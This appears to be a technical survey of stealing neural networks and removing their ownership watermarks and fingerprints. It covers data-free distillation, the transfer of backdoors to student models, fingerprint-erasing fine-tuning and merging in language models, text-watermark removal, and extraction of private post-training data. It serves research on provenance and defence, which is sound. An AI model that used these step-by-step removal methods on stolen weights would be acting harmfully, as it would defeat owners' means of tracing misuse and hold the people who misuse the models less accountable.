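The copy evaded all six tests, including a second DeepJudge measure, though only narrowly for the adversarial pictures. The thresholds for IPGuard and DeepJudge could easily shift because they are based on only two independently trained networks.

On a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the copies lost 5.6 to 6.5 points. They escaped the two watermarks tested there and DeepJudge, but scored 0.06 on IPGuard, above the threshold of 0.03 that Zong and colleagues had set, so the owner would have recognised them. Zong and colleagues still count this as a success because a threshold so close to zero would, they argue, be unreliable in practice, which may be true.

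None of the copies meets the 5-point rule of Lukas and colleagues. The looser rule of Lu and colleagues requires 90% of the original accuracy, and every copy meets it except the CIFAR-10 copy in the IPGuard and DeepJudge tests, which falls 0.2 points short. Zong and colleagues used the same settings throughout and expect that a thief who knew the owner's scheme could do better.

### Accuracy against likeness: the MetaFinger case

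For MetaFinger, Zong and colleagues also varied the thief's data. The victim was a CIFAR-10 network with 90.92% accuracy. The owner's test used 100 noisy pictures, all of which the victim classified correctly. They set the threshold at 62%, the highest score an unrelated network reached in three runs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

| Thief's pictures | Training method | Accuracy | Score on the owner's test | Detected |
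|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Plain distillation | 85.32% | 85.33% | 3 of 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain distillation | 89.37% | 98.67% | 3 of 3 |
| Generated only | IPRemover | 82.98% | 44.33% | 0 of 3 |
| Generated and 1% of the training set | IPRemover | 84.59% | 39.67% | 0 of 3 |
| Generated and 5% of the training set | IPRemover | 87.40% | 33.00% | 0 of 3 |

Plain distillation on CIFAR-100 pictures gave the most accurate copy, 1.6 points below the victim, but the owner recognised it every time. The owner could recognise even a student trained only on traffic signs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) fits this pattern. It tests whether a given teacher was the source of an open model, and its method works best on students trained by plain distillation.

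With IPRemover, real images raised the copy's accuracy and made it less similar to the victim model. An attacker with 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, could make a copy that came within 3.5 points of the victim's accuracy and escaped detection.

It is unclear from the table whether the generated pictures or the self-teaching term let the copies escape detection, because the undetected copies had both and the detected ones had neither. Zong and colleagues did not test the self-teaching term with CIFAR-100 pictures. If it prevented detection with those pictures, a thief with public photographs might get an undetected copy with little loss of accuracy. If not, escaping detection would depend on the generated pictures, which a thief can make without any data.

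They also argue that an owner would have no claim against a network trained on the generated pictures with ε = 0, since it never imitates the victim. On CIFAR-10, such networks were about 10% more accurate when trained on their pictures than on CMI's. But the pictures come from the stolen network, which the thief also used to select them, so the legal argument is far from settled. They know of no method that can trace a copy through its generated training pictures.

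### When trigger answers reach the student

A student can inherit a trigger answer only if its training inputs bring out some of the teacher's response to the trigger. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested when this happens. The paper studied backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants in a network that others will use. They work in the same way as trigger-set watermarks.

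In one experiment, researchers trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different trigger in 10% of its training pictures. They then distilled each teacher in four ways, one using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and three using no training data. Students trained on the clean pictures did not inherit the backdoors. With each of the other three methods, between three and eight of the ten triggers still worked in the students more than 90% of the time.

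In two of the three, the manufactured pictures themselves can bring the triggers back. These methods look for pictures on which teacher and student disagree. At first the student does not know the trigger, so adding it to a picture changes the teacher's answer and not the student's. If x is an ordinary picture and δ the trigger, then

KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x + δ)) = KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x)) ≥ KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)).

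The trigger increases the disagreement between student and teacher, so a search for pictures on which they disagree tends to find ones containing something like the trigger. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on those pictures and acquires the watermark.

The third method used patches cut from a single large photograph. The patches were made without the teacher and contained no triggers, yet the student still learned some of the backdoors. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities can transmit a backdoor on their own. Chen and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this effect when the stolen network's full outputs passed on more of the watermark than its top-class labels did.

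This may help explain why IPRemover succeeded. Its generators do not search for disagreement, and they mix classes within a batch, which left fewer traces of triggers in the pictures in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Its third stage also dilutes the teacher's probabilities.

Some triggers did not survive distillation. With a competitively trained generator, two faint triggers that covered the whole picture worked less than 1% of the time in the student. With a deeper teacher, the success rate of a grid pattern in the student fell from 97% to 5%, while the student's accuracy rose from 72% to 84%.

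For the triggers that do pass to the student, Hong and colleagues propose a two-part defence that a thief could also use. During distillation, the defence compares the teacher with a copy whose last layers have had their channels shuffled. Shuffling ruins the outputs for ordinary pictures, which depend on many channels, but often leaves the outputs for triggers intact because they depend on only a few. The defence therefore suppresses pictures whose outputs survive the shuffling. Towards the end of training, it searches for a single disturbance that changes the student's outputs for most pictures, and trains the student to ignore it.

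| Source of inputs | Trigger | Accuracy, plain | Triggers working, plain | Accuracy, with defence | Triggers working, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing generator | Noise-like pattern | 82.7% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 22.5% |
| Competing generator | Grid | 71.9% | 96.9% | 68.3% | 0.7% |
| CMI | Noise-like pattern | 89.1% | 99.0% | 79.8% | 8.0% |
| CMI | Square | 88.3% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 6.0% |
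| Patches of one photograph | Noise-like pattern | 82.3% | 100% | 62.3% | 21.8% |
| Patches of one photograph | Grid | 79.8% | 99.6% | 78.2% | 14.5% |

The defence added little computation in the case Hong and colleagues timed, so the thief's main loss is in accuracy, between 1.6 and 20 points. They see this as evidence that a thief could remove ownership backdoors without training data. The two results above 20% are less convincing, because students trained on clean pictures gave the target answer to the same pattern only 11% of the time. An owner with enough test pictures could still detect the difference.

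For the noise-like pattern, the CMI student with the defence did about as well as the student trained on 10,000 clean pictures, which reached 77.5% accuracy. Withholding the pictures complicated removal here but did not make the final copy worse. Both students were far less accurate than their teacher, which reached 93.8%, partly because they were smaller networks.

### Watermarks built to survive distillation

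An owner who expects distillation can tie the watermark to features the student must learn for its task. Entangled watermarks, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, train the network to process triggers and ordinary pictures with the same internal features. A student that learns the task should then learn the trigger answers too. Lukas and colleagues found the scheme robust against attacks that train a new model, but IPRemover reduced the share of working triggers on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 5%. MarkErase, a 2025 attack, also targets entangled watermarks. It detects their characteristic behaviour and suppresses it during distillation.

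CosWM uses no triggers. The owner multiplies each picture's pixels by a secret list of numbers and adds up the products. The network's probability for one chosen class rises and falls with this sum in a small cosine wave. A student model that copies the probabilities should also copy the wave. To test a suspect model, the owner measures the signal-to-noise ratio at the wave's secret frequency and counts a ratio above 8 as evidence of copying.

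In tests by Zong and colleagues, a stolen copy with a detectable CosWM watermark had a ratio of 39.8, compared with 1.9 for the IPRemover copy. But ordinary distillation may be enough to remove the watermark. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) put CosWM into ten CIFAR-100 teachers and distilled them on the teachers' own training images. The test detected the watermark in nine of the ten teachers and in none of the students, whose average ratio was about 1. The researchers caution that the signal in their teachers was fairly weak to begin with.

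Karim and colleagues propose a watermark of their own, TwinMark, based on the principle that a student inherits a watermark only through the output it imitates. It writes the same 64-bit message twice, once into the classifier's scores and once into its features. The score mark adds a small secret pattern to the scores, which depends on the predicted class. The feature mark uses 256 fixed pictures from the training set. If u(x) is the list of 128 features for picture x, scaled to length 1, and Wₖ is a secret matrix for bit k, the owner computes

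sₖ = average over the 256 pictures of u(x)ᵀWₖu(x)

and reads the bit from the sign of sₖ. An owner who finds at least 46 of the 64 bits correct can treat the suspect as a copy. The table shows the share of wrong bits when the teacher carried only one of the two marks.

| Location of the mark | Student imitates the scores | Student imitates the features |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 11.4% | 49.7% |
| Features | 48.1% | 2.7% |

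Each mark passed to the students that imitated its carrier, and the other students were at chance. With both marks, the owner recognised all ten students of each kind and 39 of 40 students with other architectures. The watermark lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points and more than doubled its training time.

Four of five standard removal attacks erased the score mark from every student. The fifth, a basic version of Neural Dehydration, left it detectable in all ten. The feature mark survived all five attacks. Every attack lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points, but unmarked students lost as much when attacked, so the loss is due more to the crudeness of the attacks than to how well the watermark is protected.

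Karim and colleagues distilled all of these students on the teacher's own training pictures, so their tests do not cover a thief who has no data and uses synthetic inputs instead. The score mark might well pass to a student trained on synthetic inputs, because the teacher adds the pattern to its answer for every input. The feature mark is less likely to pass, because the owner reads it from particular training pictures, and a student that matches the teacher on synthetic inputs may not match it closely on those pictures. Karim and colleagues note that a small distillation loss on the thief's inputs does not guarantee that the message survives.

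The score mark fails immediately against a thief who holds the weights, because the teacher adds the pattern only when it serves an answer and the thief can skip that step. In tests of this kind of theft, the feature mark survived weight rounding, pruning, added noise and ten epochs of fine-tuning in all ten teachers.

The watermark did not survive rotation. If the thief multiplies every list of features by the same rotation matrix R, all distances between pictures stay the same and the features remain as useful as before. But the owner's formula now gives u(x)ᵀRᵀWₖRu(x), which is unrelated to the secret message. In the experiment, 51% of the bits were wrong and the owner recognised none of the ten teachers. Like reordering neurons, rotation requires no pictures and does not reduce accuracy.

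A thief who only wants to classify pictures may not need the rotation. In the CIFAR-100 networks, the owner reads the feature mark from a separate output layer that the classifier does not use, so the thief could delete that layer. Karim and colleagues list deleting it among the attacks they did not evaluate.

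## Language models: the stolen model as a source of text

Someone who steals an image classifier has to reconstruct pictures from it, because the network takes in pictures but gives out only class scores. A language model gives out the same kind of data it learned from. In its main training, called pretraining, it reads text and adjusts its weights to lower the average of

−log p(next token | preceding text).

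This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies in the training text. A thief with the weights can draw a token from the model's probabilities, append it to the text and repeat. The generated text resembles the training text about as closely as the model learned to imitate it, and only computing time limits how much the thief can generate.

Whether such text helps to remove a watermark depends on where the watermark appears. Ordinary samples almost never contain the secret prompts of a trigger set, so they can serve as clean data for removing planted triggers. But if the weights mark everything the model writes, as in the scheme of Christ and colleagues, the samples' token frequencies are already shifted, and the samples can't be used to estimate the original biases.

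### Repairing a damaged model with its own text

The clearest test of repairing a model with self-generated text comes from research on compression. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the model. In *LLM-QAT*, Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023) repaired quantised versions of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, without outside text. They had the original model generate up to 1,024 tokens from a random starting token, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then trained the quantised copy to match the original's probabilities on that text.

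The table shows the average score on eight common-sense tests for a model with 7 billion weights. The compressed versions store weights in 4 bits and the signals between layers in 6 bits.

| Text used for the repair | Average score |
|---|---|
| (Original model) | 66.2% |
| None (best compression method without training) | 59.5% |
| Wikipedia articles | 58.5% |
| C4, a public collection of web text | 61.5% |
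| Own text, always choosing the likeliest token | 60.6% |
| Own text, sampled | 62.9% |
| Own text, sampled after the first few tokens | 63.1% |

The model's own text seems to have worked about as well as C4, which was part of LLaMA's training data. Its overall results were better, but nearly all of the advantage came from one test of yes-or-no questions, where the scores were 72.9% with the model's own text and 61.7% with C4. On the other seven tests, the average difference was 0.2 points.

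A thief who removes a watermark by damaging and repairing the weights could use the same method, though Liu and colleagues did not work with watermarks. The main risk for the thief is that training the model to match the original's full probabilities could restore the watermark. In image classifiers, this kind of training sometimes passed a trigger to the student even when no training picture contained it. Training on the sampled tokens alone avoids this way of passing on the watermark, and it lowered the average score only from 63.1% to 62.4%.

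### Recovering the instruction data

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on a smaller collection of instructions and good answers, a stage called post-training. They often keep this collection private even when they publish the weights. The thief can get at it through the chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's and the model's turns begin. For most models, these markers appear only in the post-training data.

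Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model generated a user's question. They then sent the question back to the model in the normal way and recorded its answer. Producing three million question-and-answer pairs took 206 hours on one graphics processor, or about $360 at cloud prices.

They selected 300,000 pairs and used them to train the public base model, which had only been pretrained. A GPT model then compared the new model's answers with those of Meta's own chat model. After a correction for length, it rated the new model's answers better 49.3% of the time, so the two were about equal. Meta had trained its chat model on more than 10 million examples, with further training on preferences between answers.

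The copy was weaker at mathematics, solving 52% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 72% for Meta's model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small share of reasoning questions in the sampled data. Adding 150,000 generated questions on mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63%. This mix used pairs from a larger Llama model.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how close such text comes to the private examples. They used OLMo 2, whose developers publish all its training data, and sampled a million texts from the version with 13 billion weights. For each text, they searched the post-training set for the closest match in meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

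Many samples closely reproduced real training examples. In one case the model wrote an arithmetic question with the same numbers, solution and correct answer as the original, changing mainly the wrong answer options. The two questions scored 0.986 on embedding similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.699 on a letter-by-letter comparison, which would have missed the copy. Barbero and colleagues estimate that letter-by-letter comparison undercounts such copying at least tenfold. Examples were more likely to be reproduced if similar ones also appeared in earlier training.

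They then trained one copy of the 7-billion-weight base version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted samples, and another on the 939,000 samples in the real post-training set. Across eight tests, the model trained on extracted data averaged 49.7% and the one trained on real data averaged 50.9%. The model trained on extracted data did better on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%), but worse on harder mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and much worse on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

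The attack also worked on models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This training does not directly teach the model to repeat the questions, yet the attack recovered some of them word for word. Barbero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a base model with 7 billion weights, on 57,000 public mathematics questions. They then extracted the same number of questions from the trained model and used them to train a fresh copy of the base model. The second model performed about as well as the first on four mathematics tests.

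Both studies therefore suggest that an owner who publishes or loses the weights also gives away much of the value of a private post-training set. However, Barbero and colleagues used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5, to filter the extracted data.

More importantly, every one of these copies started from a clean base model. This works if the owner post-trained a public base and planted the triggers during post-training, because the thief can train the same base on extracted text without reusing the marked weights. If the owner also did the pretraining and kept the base private, the thief has the text but no clean model to train on it.

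### The cost of rebuilding the weights

A thief without a clean base can start from random weights or from a damaged copy of the stolen ones. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation this takes. They were studying unlearning, which tries to remove an unwanted ability from a model, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Unlearning resembles watermark removal because the ability, like a trigger response, can remain hidden in the weights after it has disappeared from the model's behaviour.

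In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned the language quickly. A model trained from random weights to imitate the English-only one learned Korean as slowly as the English-only model did. A copy that no longer responds to the triggers may therefore still contain those responses in a recoverable form, which fits the image watermarks that returned in Ngo and colleagues' work.

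Their removal method first suppresses the ability by ordinary fine-tuning and then damages the weights:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 only noise remains. Finally, the damaged copy learns to imitate the suppressed model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities worth keeping, or has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage made the removal more thorough but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining.

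These models had only 100 million to 300 million weights, and Lee and colleagues repaired them with the original pretraining data. They damaged Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, less severely (α = 0.25) and repaired it with text amounting to only 0.015% of the original corpus. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was 4.88% lower on average, and they suspect the repair was too short.

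A rough calculation puts these amounts of text on one scale. Suppose the stolen model has N = 7 billion weights and its owner trained it on D = 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training takes about 6 operations per weight and token, and generating text takes about 2. A thief who generates T tokens and trains a model of the same size on them once therefore pays this share of the original computation:

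(2NT + 6NT) / 6ND = 4T / 3D.

The table assumes a graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the original training took about 233,000 hours.

| Tokens generated and trained on | Comparable experiment | Processor hours | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Repairing a quantised LLaMA | 16 | 0.007% |
| 850 million | Post-training OLMo 2 on extracted data | 132 | 0.06% |
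| 20 billion | (1% of the original corpus) | 3,100 | 1.3% |
| 1.2–1.6 trillion | Strongest setting of Lee and colleagues | 187,000–249,000 | 80–107% |

Generation usually runs less efficiently than training because the model produces tokens one after another. If it ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the 850 million tokens would take about 430 hours, which is still 0.2% of the original training.

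The estimate in the last row is the least certain. It comes from applying a share that Lee and colleagues measured in training steps on small models to a much larger one, then adding the computation needed to generate the text. If it is right, a thief who has to rebuild nearly all the weights from self-generated text saves little or no computation compared with training from scratch, but avoids the work of collecting a corpus. Computation is then the limiting factor, whether or not the owner withheld the data. In the first two rows, neither data nor computation is a serious obstacle, so the question is how much of the model a thief has to rebuild.

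### Erasing planted triggers

Removing the planted triggers that researchers have tested required very little rebuilding of the model. *MEraser*, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on 300 mismatched dialogues and then 600 intact ones. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The experiments ran on four consumer graphics cards.

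The three fingerprints they attacked work differently:

- **IF-SFT** uses rare material, such as classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names, and links many such prompts to one answer.
- **UTF** uses tokens that the model hardly saw in training, both as triggers and as answers.
- **HashChain** uses natural-looking prompts and gives each its own answer, chosen by a cryptographic function.

IF-SFT was the hardest to erase. About 40% of its triggers still worked after 100 mismatched dialogues, about 14% after 200, and none after 300. For UTF, 100 dialogues were enough to erase it. The attack also worked on models of other sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion weights.

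Zhang and colleagues did not compare the public Guanaco dialogues with the victims' training data, but there is little reason to expect that their method needs a close match. The mismatched dialogues are deliberately wrong, and a theoretical analysis of an earlier attack on classifiers suggests that random wrong labels make a model forget its learned answers most strongly. Only the 600 repair dialogues have to be good text, and a stolen chat model could probably write them, although the researchers did not test this.

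The capability lost is harder to measure. For UTF in Mistral-7B, perplexity fell from 5.0 to 4.1, which suggests an improvement, but the average score on five tests of reasoning and comprehension fell from 50.5% to 45.5%. For HashChain, the average score fell from 48.3% to 46.8%. A model can evidently get better at predicting ordinary text while getting worse at tasks. The perplexity figures are also inconsistent. For IF-SFT in Llama-2, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 7.3 in one comparison but only from 4.6 to 4.7 in another.

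In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on 300 intact Guanaco dialogues erased HashChain completely but left 75% of the UTF triggers and all of the IF-SFT triggers working. After fine-tuning on 6,000 dialogues from another public source, only 3% of the UTF triggers still worked, but all of the IF-SFT triggers did.

In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning failed against HashChain too. How the fingerprint was planted may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues added HashChain with LoRA and ten examples, while the later study retrained all the weights. Planting triggers more thoroughly may therefore help them resist ordinary fine-tuning.

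The later study also tested a newer fingerprint, ImF, which hides the ownership information in an answer that reads like a normal reply. ImF withstood an attack that looks for suspicious words, but not the two-phase fine-tuning. The mismatched dialogues disturb all links between prompts and answers, so a natural-looking trigger gives no extra protection. The study's own attacks leave the fingerprint in the weights and only filter the text that several models write together, but this filtering is enough for a thief who never releases the weights.

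### Merging with a second model

A thief can also weaken planted triggers without any text, by averaging the stolen weights with those of another model. This works only if both models descend from the same base, because otherwise their weights do not correspond. If B is the base, M the stolen model and E the other model, the thief computes

merged weights = B + ω(M − B) + (1 − ω)(E − B).

The difference M − B contains everything the owner added by fine-tuning, including the fingerprint. With ω = 0.5, only half of that difference remains. The triggers fail if half is too little to produce the chosen answers. The owner's useful changes also shrink, and E adds changes of its own.

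Zhang and colleagues merged fingerprinted Llama-2 models with WizardMath, a public mathematics model built on the same base. At mixing ratios of 4:6, 5:5 and 6:4, no IF-SFT or UTF triggers worked. Perplexity also fell, to about 3.9 to 4.0. But 80% of HashChain triggers still worked after an equal mix.

*Inhibitory Attacks* found merging unreliable. For ImF in Qwen2.5-7B, an equal mix suppressed every trigger, while the other ratios suppressed none. A thief who cannot see the trigger score would not know which ratio to choose.

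A thief with a clean base model can also train a LoRA add-on once to remove fingerprints and reuse it on every fingerprinted model from that base. Zhang and colleagues trained one on a clean base with the mismatched dialogues and then attached it to fingerprinted models. In most cases no triggers worked afterwards, although 37.5% survived in one UTF case.

All these shortcuts depend on access to a related unwatermarked model. Many public models share a base such as Llama-2, which their owners cannot withhold. If an owner did the pretraining and released only one watermarked version, the thief has no such model to merge with.

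### Watermarks that pass into the text

In KGW, a widely used text watermark, the software that runs the model looks at the previous n − 1 tokens and uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a green and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the scores of green tokens. To test a text of T tokens, the owner counts the green ones, G, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. With γ = 0.5, a text of 1,000 tokens with 560 green ones has z = 3.8, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. With n = 1, the green list never changes.

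A thief who runs the stolen weights can leave out the watermarking software. Owners of open models have therefore tried to put the watermark into the weights. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models to produce watermarked text by themselves, but the watermark faded when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary text.

Models can also acquire a watermark by accident. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text produces text with detectable traces of the watermark. Even when the owner did not know which prompts the student had learned from, the chance of such a result without training on the watermarked text was below 10⁻³⁰. A thief who trains a new model on a watermarked model's text may therefore copy the watermark as well as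 the model's abilities.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, examined how to avoid this. They used a watermarked chat model, GLM-4-9b-chat, to generate 200,000 questions and answers, then trained Llama student models on them. Their attacker only buys text from a service, but a thief whose stolen weights produce watermarked text faces the same problem.

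How well the student model inherits the watermark depends on n. With KGW and n = 1 or 2, the evidence in a million tokens of student text was overwhelming. With n = 3, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about 10⁻²³, and with n = 4 it was 0.14, which is not evidence of a watermark. Longer contexts produce many more rules, and the student sees each one less often. SynthID-Text, the scheme Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, left no detectable trace at n = 3. An owner can therefore make a watermark easier to inherit by using simpler rules, but this also makes the rules easier to discover.

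The most effective removal method exploits this. It compares the student's predictions before and after training on the watermarked text. For every common sequence of preceding tokens, Pan and colleagues average the predicted probabilities over all the places where the sequence occurs. What the student learned about the subject varies from place to place and mostly cancels out. The watermark pushes the same tokens up every time, so it remains. When the student writes, the software subtracts a penalty from the scores of those tokens:

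new score = old score − 2.5 × D,

where D is the estimated confidence that the watermark favours the token. The method needs neither the key nor any of the owner's training data, nor clean text from another source. The student's own state before training replaces the clean text that a thief would otherwise need for comparison.

The table shows results for a Llama student with 7 billion weights and KGW with n = 1. The probabilities are for 3,000 tokens of student text. The quality scores come from MT-Bench, in which a model grades answers out of 10. Before training on the teacher's text, the student scored 2.64.

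| Removal method | Chance of such a result without a watermark | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 3.86 |
| Rewriting the training text with another model | 10⁻⁵ | 3.04 |
| Rewriting it and avoiding the estimated green tokens | 0.80 | 2.76 |
| Penalty while the student writes | 0.012 | 3.67 |

Pan and colleagues consider the watermark completely removed by the penalty because the probability stays above 0.01. But it fell from 0.08 for 1,000 tokens to 0.03 for 2,000 and 0.01 for 3,000, as it would with a weak signal that grows with more text. If this trend continued, the probability for 10,000 tokens would be about 2 in 100,000, and the owner could identify the student. A stronger penalty might prevent this but would somewhat reduce quality. For KGW with n = 3, where the student had inherited less of the watermark, the penalty left no trace even in a million tokens.

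The penalty also leaves the student's weights unchanged, so a thief who publishes them would pass on the watermark. The exception is n = 1, where the penalty is one fixed number per token and the thief could store it as a bias in the last layer. With longer contexts, the penalty has to stay in the software that runs the model.

Mixing text from different models is another way to hide its origin. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers whose green lists were exact opposites, detection failed completely. With random keys, detection became steadily harder as they added teachers, while the student's quality stayed about the same. A thief with one stolen model could do something similar by adding text from other open models.

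### Training order as evidence for the owner

The owner's training data can also help to identify a copy. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize recently seen examples better than earlier ones. Because developers normally shuffle their data before training, a suspect model that tends to assign higher probability to later examples than to earlier ones probably descends from that particular training run. In the terms used for image classifiers, this is a fingerprint rather than a watermark.

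The owner randomly selects n training examples, measures the probability that the suspect model gives each one, and computes the rank correlation ρ between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. For an independent model, the correlation is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 is more than six standard deviations above zero, which happens by chance about once in 10 billion tests. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so the owner can make the test more sensitive by first subtracting the predictions of an unrelated model.

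Owners who use trigger sets must estimate their thresholds from a few dozen unmarked networks. Here the shuffling provides the comparison, so the owner knows the false alarm rate exactly, whatever the data contain. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most 10⁻⁸.

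The owner can even test text whose source is unknown. One test looks for overlaps between the text and different stretches of the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to repeat the last part of training, such as the final 1%, several times with the data reordered. The owner then checks whether the original model predicts the suspect text better than the retrained models.

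The order of the training data must be random and the owner must have a record of it, but both the data and the order can be public. Kuditipudi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier test that checks whether a suspect model does better on the owner's training data than on similar held-out data. That test fails if the held-out data become public, because a thief can train on them too.

Withholding the data might still make the ordering test harder to defeat. A thief who had the examples could retrain the stolen model on them in a different order, which should blur the original pattern. The pattern may or may not survive in a new model trained on the stolen model's text. The new model wouldn't be trained on the owner's examples in their original order, but the tests on text show that the stolen model's output contains some trace of that order.

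## How much of a withheld training set public corpora can replace

Public text and images can substitute for a withheld training set, as can text generated by the stolen model. Anyone can download trillions of tokens of web text, so keeping a training set secret gives little protection if it consists mainly of such text. Public collections are a much poorer substitute for data that developers buy, commission or collect from customers. Even then, a thief who wants to remove a watermark may need only inputs of the right kind, because the stolen model can supply the matching outputs.

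### Open corpora and what developers disclose

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes copies of billions of web pages. Researchers have filtered them into large text corpora, including FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. The Common Pile is limited to text that is in the public domain or has an open licence. Newer corpora cover more languages and specialist subjects. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a corpus of machine translations, and *SciLaD* (2025) one of scientific articles. The DataComp project offers links to billions of captioned images on the web.

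| Corpus | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Filtered English web pages | 15 trillion tokens at its release in 2024 |
| DCLM-Baseline | More strictly filtered English web pages | About 4 trillion tokens, from a pool of 240 trillion |
| Nemotron-CC | Web pages, some rewritten by language models | 6.3 trillion tokens |
| Common Pile | Openly licensed and public-domain text | 8 terabytes |
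| MultiSynt/MT | 155 million English documents translated into 36 languages | 4.8 trillion tokens |
| SciLaD | 11 million English scientific articles | 68.7 billion tokens |
| DataComp | Links to pictures with captions | 12.8 billion pairs, or 1.4 billion after filtering |

Developers of leading models describe their training sets only in outline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size as more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. The other sources include pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, private datasets, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, text generated by earlier GPT models, and examples created by experienced professionals. Open corpora therefore overlap with the model's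 training set, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because the summary does not give each source's share.

The amount of public text is unlikely to limit a thief. By the estimate given earlier, detecting a weak change to the bias of an ordinary token in the watermark of Christ and colleagues takes about ten million tokens of clean text. FineWeb is more than a million times larger. How well the public data cover the subjects in the private data matters more. MultiSynt/MT, for instance, adds 36 languages but no new subject matter, because every version translates the same English documents.

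### Selecting public documents with the stolen weights

A thief with a huge public corpus may want to find the few documents most like the private training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SELECT. It needs a base model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The difference between them reflects what the model learned from the private data, and SELECT looks for public documents that would change the base model in the same direction.

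For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model first labels every public document. The method then calculates the step that training on each document would cause, using only the model's last layer to save computation. It compresses each step to 4,096 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves how well two steps agree. The score of document x is

s(x) · (θ_f − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the base weights, θ_f for the fine-tuned weights and s(x) for the step, which points against the gradient. Because gradients change during training, Morris and colleagues repeat the comparison at several points on a straight line between θ₀ and θ_f.

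Simply taking the documents with the highest scores works badly because they tend to be alike. Suppose fine-tuning raised two weights by 1 each. Two nearly identical documents would each move the weights by (3, 1) and score 4, while a different document would move them by (1, 2.5) and score 3.5. The two top scorers together give (6, 2), which mainly moves the first weight. One of them and the third document give (4, 3.5), which is much closer in direction to the fine-tuning change. SELECT therefore picks documents one at a time and keeps track of their combined step.

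In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples from each of three classification tasks. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained the base model on those. The table's last column shows how much of the difference between random passages and the real data the selected passages recovered.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data | Difference recovered |
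|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on general web documents, selection lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. But for a smaller Llama model, simply choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well as SELECT (2.63 against 2.61). The public and private documents in these tests were very similar.

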